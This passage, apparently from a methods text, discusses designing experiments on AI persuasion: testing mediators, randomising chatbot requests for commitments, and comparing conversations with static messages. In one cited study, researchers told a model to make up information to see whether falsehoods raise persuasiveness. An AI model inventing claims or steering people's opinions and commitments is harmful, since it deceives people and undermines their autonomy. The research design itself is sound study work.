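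A manipulation also has to change the mediator enough to test its effect. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information to find out whether false claims were making AI more persuasive. The model was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test.

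Replies are harder to manipulate because the target decides what to say. A researcher can randomise whether the chatbot asks for a particular statement, such as whether the target intends to sign, but the question may itself have an effect. In the petition experiments, a strategy that led people through increasingly specific commitments raised signing by 20.6 points. This was about as much as most other strategies, so getting people to commit themselves had no clear advantage.

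The researcher can also prevent replies altogether. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points, and a 200-word message from the same model moved them by 6.1. But the message was also shorter than the conversation, and the model could not adapt it along the way. For a closer comparison, the researcher could show a second group the messages that the AI had written to other people, one at a time and with no way to answer. The two groups would read the same content, but the messages would suit the second group less well, and some would answer questions those readers had not asked.
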